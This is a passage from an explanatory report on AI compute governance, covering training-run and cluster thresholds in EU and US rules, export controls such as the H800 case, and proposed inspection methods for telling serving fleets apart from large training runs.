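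Capacity for such a project could also come from new construction. Anthropic expected that in 2028 frontier training would need 5-gigawatt sites and the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts for AI in total. If one such site held the largest run and u were 0.19 for the other 45 gigawatts, pooling the entire country's AI compute would make the run 2.7 times as large. The think tank IFP proposes that the federal government help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts in special zones, with faster permits and support for new power plants. Construction would take years, whereas a government could begin pooling existing machines immediately. But the new clusters would have a network designed for training, and the serving fleets could keep serving their users.

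## Rules that depend on telling serving from training

Some governments want to monitor or limit large training runs. Their rules can apply either to the run or to the machines that could perform it, and the difference matters if operators can switch a serving fleet to training.

### Thresholds on the run

According to Ord, the European Union's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has extra duties. California's recent AI safety law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so compute thresholds let a regulator concentrate on the largest models and leave most of the industry alone.

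A compute threshold for training runs doesn't count machines that could join a run but haven't. A fleet of 100,000 H100s adds nothing to any model's training total while it serves users. If it had a suitable network and trained at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and cross the EU threshold in three days. A regulator who learned of the run only then would have had very little warning. Developers can also report planned runs, but a sudden surge may not be planned until shortly before it begins.

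Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to define. Suppose a developer generates three tokens for every one it trains on. The rollouts then take 3 × 2 = 6 operations per active parameter for each trained token, the same as the update. Counting the rollouts as training would double the measured size of this part of the run.

Ord raises the further problem that more compute at deployment can substitute for training. He cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with half the EU threshold might then perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 times the threshold. The gains often level off after inference compute grows by a few factors of ten, but the serving fleet still affects what a model can do.

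### Thresholds on the cluster

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 measured both runs and clusters. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a cluster was reportable if it met three tests:

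- its machines were in a single data centre;
- data-centre networking of over 100 Gb/s connected them, directly or through one another;
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

A cluster of exactly that size would need 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, so the two thresholds are fairly consistent.

The cluster definition depended on what the machines could do, regardless of their current use, so it could cover a serving fleet. The table compares some groups of machines from earlier sections with the 10²⁰ limit.

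| Machines | Number format | Peak rate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s | 16-bit | 2% |
| One TPU 8i pod, 1,024 active chips | 4-bit | 10% |
| One TPU 8t pod, 9,600 chips | 8-bit | 60% |
| One TPU 8t pod, 9,600 chips | 4-bit | 121% |
| Colossus 1, counted as 220,000 H100s | 16-bit | 218% |

Colossus 1 would probably have been reportable both when xAI trained Grok there and after Anthropic took it over to serve Claude. DeepSeek's V3 cluster was far too small to be reportable. Judging by its GPU-hours, the V3 training run took very roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so it was also below the EU threshold.

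The two rows for the 8t pod differ because the order did not specify a number format. US export rules already had a solution. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with commenters that its old measure of chip speed was ambiguous. It switched to "total processing performance", which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An 8t chip scores 50,400 at either 4 or 8 bits.

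The single-site condition left a bigger gap for serving fleets, which are often spread across many sites. A developer with 50,000 H100s at each of twenty sites would have had about ten times the limit in total, but none of its sites would have been reportable.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule that would have dropped this condition and raised the network speed threshold to over 300 Gb/s (Federal Register, 2024). Sites joined by fast fibre could then have counted as one cluster. Sites with slower links would still have counted separately, although Google has trained small models across such links with Decoupled DiLoCo.

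Neither definition specified whether the network speed applied to each chip, each server or each cable. Google trained Gemini 2.0 on a network with roughly 130 Gb/s per chip between its two halves, which is above 100 Gb/s but well below 300 Gb/s. OpenAI's clusters give each GPU 800 Gb/s, but over eight separate 100 Gb/s links. Total bandwidth per chip matters most for training, so a future definition should probably use that. That definition still would not separate serving from training, because standard H100 servers have a 400 Gb/s network card for each GPU whether they are used for serving or training.

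The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. This clearly covers the weight updates, but may not cover the rollouts. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of large runs and new clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

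That is a small burden for information that a threshold on training runs can't provide. A surge that began just after one notice could continue for nearly three months before the next, but the government would at least know in advance where the largest clusters were and how much computing they could do.

The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A later US definition does not distinguish serving from training. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Grouping these uses is sensible for building permits,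 since they all need electricity, but the definition is of little help in determining how much training a site could do.

### The H800 as a test of limiting the links

US export controls have also tried limiting the links between chips. The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that combined high performance with high interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the H800, which is as fast as the H100 in the number formats used for AI, but whose links to other GPUs in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, instead of 900.

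DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training around these links. They avoided tensor parallelism, overlapped communication with computation and let each token use experts on at most four servers. That limit means a token crosses the network between servers at most four times instead of eight. This helped because the links inside each server, though slower than the H100's, were still faster than that network. Zhao and colleagues put the usable speed at about 160 gigabytes per second inside a server and 40 between servers.

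This took a lot of engineering and up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units. Even if faster links had freed all 20, each GPU would have had only 18 per cent more units for computation. DeepSeek has not published a matching run on H100s, so the full effect of the slower links is unknown, but they did not prevent DeepSeek from training a leading model.

The H800 is good evidence that cutting the speed of the fastest links by a bit more than half is not enough to prevent training. It is much weaker evidence against stricter limits, because the export rule did not limit the network between servers, so DeepSeek could give every GPU a 400 Gb/s network card. With 10 Gb/s links, the same layout would have been far too slow to use.

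The number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than the links between them. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. They don't name the constraints, though export controls are the obvious candidate.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security removed the interconnect limit in October 2023, before DeepSeek published V3. It cited public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The new rule restricted chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also had a high performance density (performance relative to chip area). The H800 has a total processing performance of about 15,800. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials expected the rule to cover the H800 and the similar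 A800. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests that officials may also have worried about companies training large models on larger numbers of weaker chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast links but much slower arithmetic, so it serves users well but is poor at pre-training. The limit on arithmetic separated serving from pre-training much better than the limit on links had, but it did little to restrict reinforcement learning, because a chip that serves users well can also generate rollouts.

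More recent export policy doesn't distinguish between serving and training. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a policy of denial to case-by-case review. Its main conditions concern American supply, the recipient's security and independent testing of the chips.

### Allowing serving while preventing large runs

Some researchers have proposed much stricter limits for a possible agreement to slow AI development. Developers could keep serving users, but inspectors would make large training runs impractical or at least detectable. Most of the proposals rely on a difference in network traffic, since pre-training sends huge amounts of data between groups of chips, while serving mostly sends text.

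#### Removing the fast network

The simplest measure is to disconnect the fast cables between racks and leave only ordinary connections, at perhaps 100 megabytes per second per rack. If each rack trained its own copy of the trillion-parameter model from earlier, each would have to send nearly 4 terabytes per step. Sending that much would take about 11 hours, compared with a few seconds for a normal step.

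Serving would suffer less, as long as the model fits in one rack. A trillion parameters at 8 bits take up 1 terabyte, and a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of memory. DeepSeek's decode groups, which spread a model over 18 servers, would probably have to shrink. Prefill and decode would have to share a rack, because the cache for a 10,000-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3 would take seven seconds to move between racks. Loading a new trillion-parameter model over the remaining connection would take nearly three hours.

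Supporters think governments could do this securely with a year's preparation, which is plausible because it needs no new technology. The main objection is low-communication training, which can cut traffic several hundredfold. Nobody has shown that it works at the frontier, and each group of chips must still hold a whole copy of the model. But racks are growing, and a Rubin rack can already hold the trillion-parameter model's 16 terabytes of training state. A rule that leaves each rack intact will therefore allow more training as racks improve.

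#### Limiting bandwidth

Inspectors could also attach devices that cap the data rate on the remaining cables. Some proposals set the cap as low as 100 kilobytes per second per rack, which is enough for the average text traffic of a large fleet.

A busy rack may need much more than the average. At the theoretical limit for DeepSeek-V3 on InfiniBand, each GPU produces a little under 20 kilobytes of text per second, so 72 GPUs at that rate would need more than 1 megabyte per second. A 1-megabyte image would take ten seconds to leave the rack even with no other traffic, and a video service would be practically impossible. Loading the trillion-parameter model would take almost four months, so inspectors would have to provide a separate, faster channel for approved models.

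Proposers think such devices could be in place within about a year. But rollouts are also text, so a cap loose enough for users' answers would restrict them very little. The cap would mainly delay the weight updates sent to the rollout machines. How much this would slow reinforcement learning depends on how often those machines need new weights and how far developers can compress the updates, and both are changing quickly.

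#### Recomputing samples of output

Inspectors could instead check what the machines are doing. The developer declares which model it is running. The inspectors record the traffic and rerun a random sample of requests on machines they trust. If the answers match, the declared model probably produced them.

Checking 1 per cent of requests would take at most about 1 per cent of the compute used to serve all of them, and probably less, because the inspectors already have the whole answer and can process it in one pass, as in prefill. Privacy is a more serious problem than compute, since the inspectors' machines would have to process users' conversations. Developers would also have to show their model weights to the inspectors or run them on hardware that both sides trust.

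If 1 per cent of answers came from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. But answers from the declared model don't always match either, because of small rounding differences between chips. Current prototypes leave about 1 per cent of output unexplained, and supporters of strict verification want to reduce that to below 0.01 per cent. They think this is probably achievable, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it publicly.

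Matching answers also don't show what else the machines did. A fleet could answer every request with the declared model and still have idle time for other work, especially at night.

#### Reinforcement learning and stricter checks

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for all of these measures because so much of it is ordinary inference. In the earlier illustration, rollouts took 73 per cent of the chip time and only 27 per cent needed a training cluster. An agreement covering only serving fleets could therefore still allow most of a reinforcement-learning run. It would also have to cover the smaller clusters that update the weights, and inspectors would need a reliable count of every developer's chips.

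Some proposals also require operators to account for more than 95 per cent of each machine's computation or memory. Accounting for computation would be awkward, because a compliant fleet may use only 5 or 10 per cent of its arithmetic capacity during decode. Memory is more promising, since weights and users' caches fill much of it at busy times. During quiet hours, operators would have to turn machines off or fill the unused memory with data that inspectors could check.

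Another proposal is to clear the machines' memory every few minutes, so they can't build up the state that training needs. This would greatly reduce serving capacity. Ant Group's system took over four minutes to start a large model from nothing, so clearing such a machine every ten minutes would waste about 40 per cent of its time. Even supporters of verification doubt that frequent clearing is practical.

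They hope that the strictest measures would delay training by at least a year, giving governments time to develop checks built into the chips. That estimate assumes today's training methods. Communication limits work only while training needs much more communication than serving, and developers already have commercial reasons to reduce that difference.
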